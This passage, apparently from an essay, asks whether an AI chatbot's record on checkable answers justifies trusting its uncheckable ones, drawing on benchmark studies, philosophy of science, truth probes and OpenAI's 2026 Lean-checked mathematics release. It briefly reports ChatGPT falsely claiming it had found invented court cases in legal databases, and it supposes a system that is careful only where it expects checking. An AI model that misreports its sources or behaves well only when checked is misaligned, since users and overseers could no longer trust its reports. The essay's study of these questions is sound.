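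One model they describe is a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical problem from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, demands only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, so the model should do well, and it got 90.5% right. On OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, it got 13.3%. Both are maths benchmarks, so a user who checked the model only on school problems and recorded the result under "maths" would greatly overestimate its reliability on olympiad problems if they relied on that record.

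The scales also help explain scores that overall difficulty doesn't explain. The same model got 61.8% on an easier olympiad set and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA requires less reasoning than the olympiad problems, but the model scores lower on it because it requires more knowledge of the natural and applied sciences. A domain label or a single difficulty rating would not have shown this.

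Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model on that model's own successes and failures. The predictor uses a question's ratings to estimate the probability that the model will answer that question correctly. To test it, they paired questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, and measured how often the predictor gave the correctly answered question a higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%, as would using the model's average accuracy as the prediction for every question.

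Zhou and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint that the predictor put the two questions in the right order 84% of the time on kinds of task it had seen in training. This average gives more weight to stronger models. The figure fell to 81% when they withheld whole tasks from training and to 75% when they withheld whole benchmarks. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

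We can convert these figures into the share of errors a user would catch. Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of questions wrong, a user has time to check 30% of its answers, and the predictor's doubt scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If she picks answers at random, she will find about 30% of the errors. If she checks the answers the predictor rates most doubtful, she will find about 71% of the errors on familiar tasks and about 58% on a new benchmark. Both are much better than random checking, but she would still miss more than four in ten errors on the new benchmark.

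The published version also reports that these ratings predict success better than grouping questions by domain does. This supports Elliott's idea that types of difficulty are a better unit than subjects, although Elliott was writing about scientific methods. The ratings also meet the condition that a user must be able to classify a question before she knows whether the answer is right, since GPT-4o can rate a question without seeing the chatbot's answer.

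The predictors' accuracy on new benchmarks fell most for models that reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues think wider training data would restore it, which is plausible but untested. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which later models have overtaken, and the battery contained few questions too hard for the best models. The predictors were trained only on questions with known answers, so relying on them for claims that nobody can check requires a further assumption.

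### Faults in the benchmarks

All this evidence depends on benchmarks, and many of them measure poorly. Zhu cites Andrew Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53% came with any evidence that they measure what their makers claim. Only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparisons between models. Zhu also cites Mubashara Akhtar and colleagues, who found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning roughly that the best models score too high for the benchmark to separate them.

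Zhou and colleagues found a different fault when they rated the questions. Many benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty in the ability they are meant to measure, or also rely heavily on other abilities. One example in their preprint is a civil service examination that is meant to test logical reasoning but also requires considerable skill in several other areas. Some benchmarks contain questions that resemble ones in a model's training data, so the model may answer them correctly from memory. Others are hard only because they pack many simple problems into one question, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

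These faults can bias, in either direction, a test of whether one verdict can cover every domain. Random error makes abilities look less correlated than they are. If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.9, but only 80% of the variation in each benchmark's scores reflects real differences between models, the observed correlation will be about 0.72. A tester might then conclude that the domains need separate verdicts when they don't.

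Faults that benchmarks share strengthen the correlation between their scores. If questions from two benchmarks leaked into the training data of the same models, those models would do well on both by remembering the answers, and their scores would wrongly suggest a general ability. This is the same problem as six of Perrin's thirteen procedures relying on one mistaken assumption. Someone has to look for the shared fault to remove it, because adding more leaked benchmarks will only strengthen the correlation.

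Jackson and colleagues' benchmark may have a fault of this kind too. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, generated and filtered all the questions, and the researchers acknowledge that its style could favour models from the same family.

### What people infer from the answers they have seen

Most users judge what else a chatbot can do from how it answers a few of their questions, rather than from a factor analysis. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measures these judgments, since they determine which questions people will trust a model with.

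Their framework explains how a better model could lead to worse results. Imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a better one that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user sees that the first is good only at arithmetic and uses it only for that, so all its answers are right. After some success with the second, she concludes that it is good at maths and uses it for all three subjects. If she asks equal numbers of questions about each, a third of the answers she relies on are wrong.

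An online survey tested how people generalise about a language model's reliability. Each respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two well-known benchmarks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the survey concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to make a difference. It collected 18,972 responses.

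People's revisions followed a pattern that a small language model, BERT, could learn from the text of the two questions. Given one case where people revised and one where they didn't, it identified the revision 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was correct. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which suggests that people react more to mistakes.

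Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight language models. A model scores well if people would expect it to succeed on the questions it gets right and fail on those it gets wrong. The second condition counts for more when the stakes are higher. A person who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely than not to be right is treating misplaced trust and misplaced doubt as equally bad. If she requires 99% confidence, she is treating misplaced trust as 99 times worse.

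At the 50% threshold, the strongest model, GPT-4, scored highest, with 0.569, while the weakest, the small model Alpaca, scored 0.466. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored lowest, with 0.379, and Alpaca highest, with 0.392. This is probably because a capable model gives people more right answers to generalise from, so they also expect it to succeed on questions it will get wrong. In one case from the survey, people who saw a model work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

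The reversal is the best-known finding but the least secure. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would believe the model's wrong answers. The figures imply an average belief of slightly over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, with GPT-4 only a point or two higher. A gap that small could easily be chance, since the figures come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs are also BERT's estimates, and nobody in the experiment decided whether to use a real model for real work. The results do show that people had too much confidence in the wrong answers of both strong and weak models.

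Other experiments support the general point, though they aren't replications of the reversal. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux found in 2024 that people apply human ideas of difficulty to a language model even where these don't fit. We expect someone who can do calculus to be able to add, for example, and this is nearly always true of people. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

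There is some reason to expect reliability in one domain to carry over to another. The factor studies show that abilities are highly correlated across models, and each generation of AI in recent years has improved at almost everything. But these comparisons between models don't show that a single model is equally reliable in every domain. The colleague who wants to ask about fire safety can reasonably prefer the chatbot with the better general scores, but she shouldn't expect it to score 90% on fire safety because it scored 90% on planning. If a wrong answer could leave a building without a usable exit, she should check some of its fire-safety answers before relying on any.

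## Extending trust from claims that can be checked to claims that cannot

The colleague can check some of the chatbot's fire-safety answers by reading the regulations. She can't look up others, such as an estimate of how long a particular old timber floor would survive a fire, and she can't test that estimate without burning the building down. She has only the chatbot's record on claims she could check, and she has to decide whether that record is evidence about the rest, a problem similar to one Galileo had in 1610.

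### Galileo's telescope

Galileo saw points of light near Jupiter through his telescope and took them to be moons. Critics could reply that the telescope itself produced the lights, and nobody could go to Jupiter to look. *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy* (Magnus, 2003) describes Galileo's answer, following an account by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Galileo could point the telescope at a distant building from a balcony, and anyone could see details that they would otherwise have had to walk closer to see. After such tests in Venice, nobody worried that the telescope would fail in London, but people did think that the sky might be different, because Aristotelian philosophy taught that the heavens were unlike the earth and never changed.

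Galileo had to make that difference seem as irrelevant as the difference between Venice and London. He used the fact that human eyesight has no sharp limit. Sharp-eyed people could see some details unaided that everyone else could see only through the telescope, and the two groups agreed about what they saw, even in the sky. He also listed changes in the supposedly unchanging heavens, which weakened the reason for expecting the telescope to fail there. And he gave telescopes to other people, whose observations became increasingly consistent.

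Kitcher built a general defence of realism on this episode in *Real Realism* (2001) and called it the Galilean strategy. His opponent argues that we should rely on a method only where we can check it independently. Since we can check only what we can observe, we should stay agnostic about its results for unobservable things. Kitcher agrees that we can test a method only on things we can check, but denies that it works only on those things. He takes Galileo's tests on Venetian buildings as evidence that the telescope was also reliable beyond Venice.

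In Magnus's account, the strategy has two premises. The first is that the method gives right answers on matters we can check without it, up to and along the vague boundary with matters we can't. The second is that people's reasons for thinking the boundary makes a difference are mistaken. The conclusion is that the method also gives right answers beyond the boundary.

Magnus thinks that having no reason to expect failure isn't a reason to expect success, so the argument needs a third premise, that there is some positive reason to think the method's success carries over. With an instrument, such a reason is easy to find. A microscope is the same object, used in the same way, whether we look at the date on a coin or at a single-celled paramecium. Venetians had a positive reason to trust the telescope in London because they believed that light behaves the same way everywhere.

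### Moving the boundary in small steps

Van Fraassen, who is agnostic about unobservable things, objects to this use of microscopes. If we see a tree reflected in water, we can also look at the tree and confirm that the reflection resembles it. We can't look directly at a paramecium, so we are only supposing that the microscope's image resembles anything. He doesn't think this supposition is irrational, but thinks we are equally free not to make it.

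An example from Ian Hacking supports the supposition. Technicians draw a metal grid large enough to see, shrink it photographically, and look at the result through a microscope. They know what they should see because they made the grid. Magnus imagines a series of such grids, from one that everybody can see to one that nobody can see unaided. If the microscope shows all of them correctly, it would be odd to stop trusting it just past the limit of the sharpest human eye.

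The same argument then works for the electron microscope, which we can compare with the optical one wherever their ranges overlap. Van Fraassen has said he doesn't much mind if people reject his agnosticism about optical microscopes, provided they accept it about electron microscopes. Magnus argues that this concession is hard to limit to optical microscopes, because each instrument we accept gives us a way to check the next.

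In *What Is Kitcher's Real Realist Really a Realist about?*, Egg finds a similar chain in particle physics. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 to account for energy that seemed to disappear when certain nuclei decayed. The neutrino became part of a successful theory, but so had the ether, and Egg thinks the neutrino's status in 1950 was still like the ether's. Then Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected the positron and neutron that a neutrino should produce when it hits a proton, and ruled out other causes of the signals. Someone who already believed in positrons and neutrons now had good reason to believe in neutrinos. Egg suggests repeating the argument backwards, to more and more familiar things, until it reaches ones that everybody accepts.

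Longer chains are less reliable, though. If five independent steps are each 90% likely to be sound, the whole chain has only a 59% chance of being sound. Its conclusion may also be modest. Egg admits that a critic could describe the result as belief in "something" that has certain effects, with no account of what it is. Suárez (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Galilean Strategy, and Representation*, accepts the Galilean strategy and the existence of unobservable things, but denies that these imply that our representations match reality even approximately.

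### Why success in general is not an instrument

Kitcher also wanted to use the strategy for a much larger purpose, to show that we may infer a theory's truth from its success. He imagines someone with theories about things that are temporarily hidden from her. Some of the theories succeed and some fail. Later she finds out which were true and discovers that success and truth usually went together. Kitcher thinks she can extend this correlation to things that stay hidden, just as Galileo extended his tests to Jupiter.

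False claims can also lead to success. As Magnus points out, "Smoking is bad for me" might help someone give up cigarettes, but so might "Evil aliens will smite me if I light up again." Kitcher therefore counts only success at prediction and intervention, in tasks where mistakes lead to failure. The success must also extend over a wide range of applications that require fine distinctions, and it can't depend on errors cancelling out.

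Magnus objects that this version doesn't satisfy the third premise. All uses of one microscope involve the same glass, but it isn't clear what a successful theory of weather and a successful theory of genes have in common besides success. Without a positive reason to think they form a single kind, an anti-realist can reasonably refuse to generalise from one to the other. Kitcher would put the burden on the anti-realist to show that the boundary matters, but Magnus thinks this assumes what is in dispute.

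In a later essay, *Pragmatism and Realism*, Kitcher calls his realism piecemeal and says that there may sometimes be excellent grounds for not believing a successful theory. He also explains why he expects success to indicate truth. When a stranger finds her way across a district with a map, we explain her success by the match between the map's symbols and the streets, and he thinks we should explain a molecular biologist's success with a genetic map in the same way. He distinguishes this kind of success from popularity, which tunes and recipes also achieve. His explanation is persuasive for both kinds of map, but much of its force comes from our knowing what a map's parts stand for and how its user relies on them, and that knowledge is specific to the case. So Magnus seems right to criticize the Galilean strategy, which is a good retail argument about telescopes but a doubtful wholesale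 argument about success.

To extend trust from an AI model's checkable answers to its uncheckable ones, we need to know whether the model produces both in relevantly similar ways. Kitcher wasn't writing about AI, but a model may at first seem more like a telescope than a collection of theories, because a developer's computers apply the same huge set of numbers to every question. But a single object can do different jobs by different means, which is why a dentist's success with teeth is no reason to trust her about tax.

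### Magnus's doubts about chatbots

More than twenty years after his paper on Kitcher, Magnus argued in *On trusting chatbots* that we have no good way to decide whether to believe what a chatbot writes. He considered five methods that people use to judge claims they find online.

People often believe a source because of its authority. Magnus says that a chatbot can't have any, because it has a model of how people write but no independent model of what they write about. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT answered that it had found them in legal databases, which it had no way to consult. Magnus considers the counterexample of a language model that developed an internal representation of the board after researchers trained it on records of Othello games. He replies that the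 researchers trained it on nothing else, whereas a chatbot's training text also includes gossip about the game and essays on Shakespeare's play, any of which could affect its answer.

A plausible style is a useful sign of knowledge in people, since those who can write like physicists usually know some physics, but chatbots acquire the style whether or not their content is right. Checking whether the content is plausible only helps a reader reject ridiculous claims. When a claim sounds reasonable, she would normally want to know whether the speaker was asserting it or guessing, and Magnus says that chatbots make no such distinction. She could also compare several sources, but Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is hardly better than asking one, and that someone who consults more reliable sources has little need of the chatbot.

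The remaining method, which the colleague would be using, is to test a source on questions whose answers we already know. Magnus says this works with ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if a source's reliability ended exactly where our own knowledge does. If an encyclopedia is right about every bird we know, we can reasonably believe what it says about one we don't.

Magnus gives an example from his own field of how extending trust in this way fails. The argument from inductive risk holds, roughly, that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers have discussed this argument widely, but a related idea, the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, appears under that name in only a handful of papers, all by Magnus. When he asked ChatGPT about the thesis directly, the reply was that it had no information, but when he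 asked about inductive risk first, it produced several paragraphs on the thesis. The answer about inductive risk could be quite good even when the answer about the thesis was badly wrong. One answer listed the thesis's namesakes as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which is obviously false from the name alone. Other answers had the right names, so their errors were harder to catch. A reader who knew about inductive risk would have tested ChatGPT on it, been satisfied, and then believed a falsehood about the thesis.

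Magnus ran this example on ChatGPT 3.5 from its release in late 2022 through the end of 2023, and he notes that the output varied with the prompt. The example shows that the method can fail, but not how often. Magnus also says that a chatbot's reliability on one topic is "little indication of what is likely to happen next". That seems too strong, since Zhou and colleagues trained predictors on a model's past successes and failures, and these did much better than chance on benchmarks that weren't used in training.

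In this example, ChatGPT answered honestly when Magnus asked about the thesis first, and badly only when he asked about it after the question that would have served as the test. A chatbot's earlier answers become part of the text from which it produces the next one, whereas pointing a telescope at a bell tower doesn't change what it shows of Jupiter. A user can at least avoid this problem by testing in one session and asking her real question in another.

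Another reason for doubt, which Magnus doesn't give, is that the limits of the user's knowledge and the chatbot's may have a common cause. If few people have written about a subject, the user is less likely to know about it, and the model had less text to learn from. Developers can also train a model by rewarding right answers only where a person or program can tell which answers are right. So it wouldn't be much of a coincidence if the chatbot became unreliable just where its claims can no longer be checked.

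### What search and tools change

Many chatbots in 2026 can search the web, query databases and run calculations, so some of Magnus's premises need revising. One is that a chatbot has no way of consulting a legal database, which is false of a chatbot that can search one. A chatbot with search might also find Magnus's papers on the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis and report what they say. It can link to them too, so the user can check some claims that they couldn't before.

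His point about guessing was probably too strong by the time he published it. The 2025 models that Jackson and colleagues tested declined many of the questions they couldn't answer, though some declined far more often than others. It takes measurement to find out how informative a model's expressions of doubt are.

Other premises still hold. Developers change models without telling users, and a search tool may return different pages tomorrow. Earlier parts of a conversation still influence later ones. A chatbot can also find the right document and misreport it.

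Tools also make it harder to extend trust, because a system with search may use one method on checkable claims, which often have published answers, and another on the rest. Suppose a user asks a chatbot ten questions whose answers are easy to find online, and it searches for each and gets all ten right. Her eleventh question is about something nobody has published, so the chatbot answers without a source. The ten successes are evidence about its searching, which didn't produce the eleventh answer. In that respect, a good record could be more misleading for a system with tools than for one without. The user can reduce the risk by checking whether the chatbot searched, and by testing it on questions that she can answer but a search can't.

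### When it is reasonable to extend a record

Both of Magnus's papers suggest what a user would have to establish before applying a track record to claims she can't check. Neither sets out such conditions for AI, so what follows extends their arguments.

The system should produce both sets of claims by the same method, just as the microscope argument requires looking through the same microscope. Using the same product is not enough, because a model that calculates some answers and recalls others is using two methods. The inference fails if the source can tell which claims someone will check, because it can then be careful with only those.

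The checkable and uncheckable claims should also overlap in difficulty. Galileo had details that sharp-eyed people could just make out, and Magnus's imagined grids cross the limit of eyesight gradually. Some claims are uncheckable for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. For example, a chatbot may summarise a confidential letter that its user isn't allowed to see, which is no harder than summarising one she can read. But if claims are uncheckable because they are too complicated for her to follow, they will probably all be harder than the ones in the record.

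If accuracy falls as claims get closer to the boundary of what can be checked, the average accuracy of the checked claims overestimates the accuracy of claims beyond it. The user therefore needs to look at the trend as well as the average.

The best support comes from claims that nobody could check when the system made them but that somebody checked later. Magnus and Callender thought that nothing confirms a true theory in the way that symptoms eventually confirm a medical test, but later events do confirm or refute many of an AI system's claims. A forecast comes true or doesn't, and a surgeon finds out whether the system was right about a tumour on a scan. A user can save the system's answers with their dates and score them afterwards. Old questions whose answers are already public are weaker tests, because the model may have read the answers in training. The scores can also mislead if only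 some of the correct answers come to light. If surgeons operate only on patients whom the system thinks have tumours, nobody discovers the tumours that it missed.

### How extrapolation can fail

In an invented example, an accountancy firm grades tax questions by how many rules interact in them. It can check questions with up to four rules against worked examples that the tax authority publishes. For questions with more rules, it has to wait for the authority's decision. The firm tests three AI systems on 100 questions at each of the first four levels. A year later, it learns from the authority's decisions how accurate each system was on the harder questions.

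| Interacting rules | Could the firm check at the time? | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| 2 | Yes | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | Yes | 95% | 88% | 95% |
| 5 | No | 94% | 72% | 61% |
| 6 | No | 93% | 35% | 38% |

All three systems average 95% on the questions the firm could check. System B's error rate rises from level to level, from 1% to 2%, 5% and 12%, so its accuracy will probably keep falling as rules are added, but it is hard to say how far. A straight line through the four error rates predicts an accuracy of 82% with six rules. If the error rate instead keeps multiplying by 2.4, as it did between three rules and four, the prediction is 31%. With 100 questions at each level, both patterns fit the checked results reasonably well.

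System C is worse for the firm because nothing in its record distinguishes it from system A. Suppose system C's developer had trained it on the tax authority's worked examples, which stop at four rules. It would have learned to match new questions to those examples, and would have had nothing to match the harder questions to. The firm was using the same examples to check the system's answers, so the system would have become unreliable at the point where the firm could no longer check it. A larger test of the same kind would have made the firm more confident without revealing the problem.

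A small test just past the boundary would have helped. The firm can't afford to have a specialist work out every five-rule question, but it might pay for ten. System A would get at least nine of the ten right about 88% of the time, and system C about 5% of the time. The firm could also build hard questions backwards from answers it already knows, as the technicians who made the grids did. But invented questions may differ from clients' questions, so it would still want some real ones.

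### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Researchers can imitate the problem of claims that can't be checked by pretending that they can't check hard questions. They train a model only on easy questions, then test it on hard ones using answers they had set aside. Peter Hase and colleagues reported encouraging results in 2024. Models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard questions in the same subject as models trained on hard data.

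Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, repeated the idea with a finer measure of difficulty. They collected the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, covering school science, mathematics, professional knowledge and several kinds of reasoning. From these, they estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, using a formula from educational testing:

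P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty into ten groups of equal size. They then trained a model on one group at a time, tested it on the other nine, and measured how much the training had changed its accuracy. They did this with seven models from the Qwen and Llama families, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

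Training helped most on the groups of questions closest in difficulty to the training group, and helped less as the gap grew. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of professional and academic questions, training on the easiest group improved results on other easy groups, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. When the gap was large, models sometimes did worse than before training. Training on the hardest questions in BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, also made a model worse at the easy ones.

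Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. On the school science benchmark, training barely helped at any level. Each group there contained only 117 questions, so the model may have learned too little for there to be any improvement to carry over. Kordi and colleagues also used only small models and one training method. In 2024, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found that a reward model, which scores another model's answers, could generalise from easy tasks to hard ones even when the model producing the answers did not.

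The experiment measures how far the benefit of training extends, not whether an existing system's record predicts its later accuracy, so it doesn't directly test the firm's problem either. But it is relevant to how such systems are developed, because developers who can grade only the easier answers may have to rely on training that improves the harder ones less.

Kordi and colleagues' comparison with human judgments is more directly useful. They checked whether questions that were hard for models were also hard by human standards, such as school grade, length, number of reasoning steps or an expert's rating. For most measures the correlation was weak or absent. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K's school maths problems, but at −0.08 on a harder maths benchmark. The accountancy firm grades questions by the number of rules because more rules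 make them harder for accountants. The firm can't assume that a five-rule question lies just past the boundary for the system too, unless it confirms that the system's errors follow the same scale.

### Truth detectors

Other experiments study what happens inside the models. As a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Researchers collect these numbers for many sentences known to be true or false, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the true sentences from the false ones. A linear probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results, which amounts to finding a direction in the model's internal space that runs from false to true. If the same direction worked for every subject, researchers could train a probe on checkable claims and use it to judge uncheckable ones.

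A probe can be accurate on the kind of statement it was trained on and systematically wrong on a slightly different kind. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a probe on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." They measured how often a probe rates a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the early layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe was nearly perfect on these statements. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", it scored close to 0, which means it almost always rated the false statement higher. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The early probe had apparently picked up a feature that goes with truth in positive sentences and with falsehood in negative ones.

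Poulis and colleagues then made the statements harder without changing the subject. One set said how many of two listed cities were in a given country, and another did the same for five cities. A probe fitted on the two-city statements scored 0.57 on the five-city ones, barely better than guessing, while a probe fitted on five-city statements scored 0.82. The model's internal numbers therefore contained information about which five-city statements were true, but the probe fitted on the easier statements mostly missed it. Fitting the better probe required five-city statements already marked true or false, and nobody has such marked examples for claims that can't be checked.

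They explain the failure by noting that a model can check and compare facts about two cities without counting, but has to keep count with five. The two tasks look alike to a reader, but the model seems to use a shortcut for the easier one, as system C did with its worked examples. The signal for truth appeared in early layers for the two-city statements and in late layers for the five-city ones, which gives this explanation some support.

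The results for arithmetic were similar. Probes fitted on equations with one operation did much worse on equations with two and worse still on those with three, and one fitted on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Yet a probe fitted on one-operation equations scored 0.96, on average, on simple statements about cities. It transferred better from arithmetic to geography than from easy arithmetic to harder arithmetic, which further supports grouping claims by type of difficulty as well as by subject. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the drop. The models had at most nine billion parameters, and Poulis and colleagues tested only linear probes that read the end of each statement. They say that the models could hold information about truth in some other form.

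Other researchers have trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers are right, which is closer to what a user wants to know. Hadas Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that such probes often fail in new domains. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), they also found that the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, so the direction for one task is almost no help with another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a more mixed result, in which probes carried over among three benchmarks of general factual questions but generally not to new kinds of task. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adds that not every language model has a consistent truth direction.

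*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that these results are compatible because a model can contain several truth directions, some specific to a domain and others general. A probe fitted on one dataset may find a specific direction and fail elsewhere. The paper cites a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues in which the accuracy of such probes fell by about 25% on unfamiliar data, while probes fitted on more than 40 varied datasets carried over well. Using varied datasets provided some of the same kind of reason to trust the probes on new cases that Galileo's tests on the ground and in the sky provided for the telescope. But all the datasets had known answers, so the study can't show that the same direction still separates true from false where nobody knows the answers.

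## Weighing the evidence for a single claim

Fitting a truth probe requires statements already labeled true or false. When nobody can supply them, a user can still look for evidence about the specific claim she wants to check, as the tenant did when she read the ordinance. Looking for evidence this way is the closest thing in AI to a retail argument in science.

Some of this evidence depends much less on the AI system than the rest. If a computer checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, it makes no difference who or what wrote the proof. Rerunning a calculation depends on the system a little more, because the system usually chose what to calculate. Opening a source comes next, because the system may have selected it, and then an independent derivation. A derivation can be done without the system, but in practice whoever does it has often read the system's answer first. Agreement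 between models is useful only if the models don't share the mistake. Asking the same model again or asking how sure it is depends on the system most, because the system then supplies all the evidence.

### How much a check adds to a track record

Suppose a planner in the buildings department gets a new answer from the chatbot that was right about 61% of planning rules. She compares it with a short official guide. In this invented example, 95% of true answers and 10% of false ones pass the comparison. By Bayes's theorem, if the answer passes, the probability that it is true is:

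(0.61 × 0.95) ÷ (0.61 × 0.95 + 0.39 × 0.10) = 94%

She could have asked the chatbot again instead. If it repeats 95% of its true answers and 70% of its false ones, a repeated answer is only 68% likely to be true.

| Check | True answers that pass | False answers that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing with the guide | 95% | 10% | 94% | 8% |
| Asking the chatbot again | 95% | 70% | 68% | 21% |

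True answers pass both checks equally often, so the checks differ only in how often false answers pass. A pass multiplies the odds that the answer is true by 95 ÷ 10, or 9.5, for the first check, and by 95 ÷ 70, or about 1.4, for the second. Asking again is more useful when the answer changes, because true answers rarely change. She should then lower her probability that the original answer is true from 61% to 21%.

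As in the disease test, the result depends on the base rate. If only 10% of the chatbot's answers in a domain are right, passing the comparison with the guide would raise the probability that an answer is right to just 51%.

She can multiply the effects of two checks only if a false answer that passes one is no more likely than other false answers to pass the other. Perrin's argument for molecules relied on the same condition. Two checks that meet this condition, each as good as the guide, would take her from 61% to 99%. But if the second check is another guide copied from the first, she stays at 94%.

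### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

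Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release came with a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. OpenAI warned that some of the other results could contain errors. The release is a good example of claim-level evidence, because someone judging only by the model's overall track record would trust a result with a Lean proof no more than one without.

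OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing the website Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs.

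Reports disagree about who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The difference matters for the remaining manuscripts because, if outsiders found the error, OpenAI's own checks had missed it.

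The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this is only a minimum for the share that need correction, because it covers one day of corrections. thezvi argues that the model's checking must be pretty good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found more by now. The strength of this argument depends on how many of the manuscripts anyone has read closely, since an error can survive for a long time in a paper that experts give up on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field and found only seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

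Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he was worried about the results without Lean proofs, which made up more than half of the total. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that its model had failed to solve. Outsiders can't tell how selective the release was without seeing those failures.

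The results with Lean proofs are a poor track record for the rest, even though the same model produced both groups, mostly by the same procedure. Nobody can write a valid Lean proof of a false theorem, so all the false results are in the group without proofs. Suppose that, of every 100 main results, 90 are true and 42 have Lean proofs. All ten false results are then among the other 58, so only 48 of those, or 83%, are true. The unproved group would contain a smaller share of true results than the release as a whole even if OpenAI had chosen at random which results to try to formalise. If it started with the easiest to formalise, the two groups may also differ in difficulty.

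### What Lean checks

Mathematicians had a reason to want computer checking long before language models. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to certify it by computer.

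A Lean user writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the rules and the definitions in use. It doesn't matter how long the proof is, how badly it reads or whether an AI wrote it. A sign error that breaks the argument makes the check fail.

An author can cheat by using the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a missing proof provisionally, with a warning, or by adding an axiom that assumes the difficult part. Anyone relying on the result should check that the code does neither. The kernel could also have a bug, though it is small and many people have used it.

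A bigger worry is that the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot to prove in Lean that her stock minus her orders can never be negative. If the chatbot represents both as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean will accept a proof immediately, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so three minus five is zero. The theorem is true and the proof is valid, but they don't show that she has enough stock to fill her orders.

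This kind of mismatch can arise more easily in research mathematics. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Yang–Mills theory is a framework behind modern particle physics, and saying that it "exists" means that it can be given a rigorous mathematical definition. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI left a committee of five physicists to decide what to do with the 1,147-page proof. The committee later released the Lean code with an assessment.

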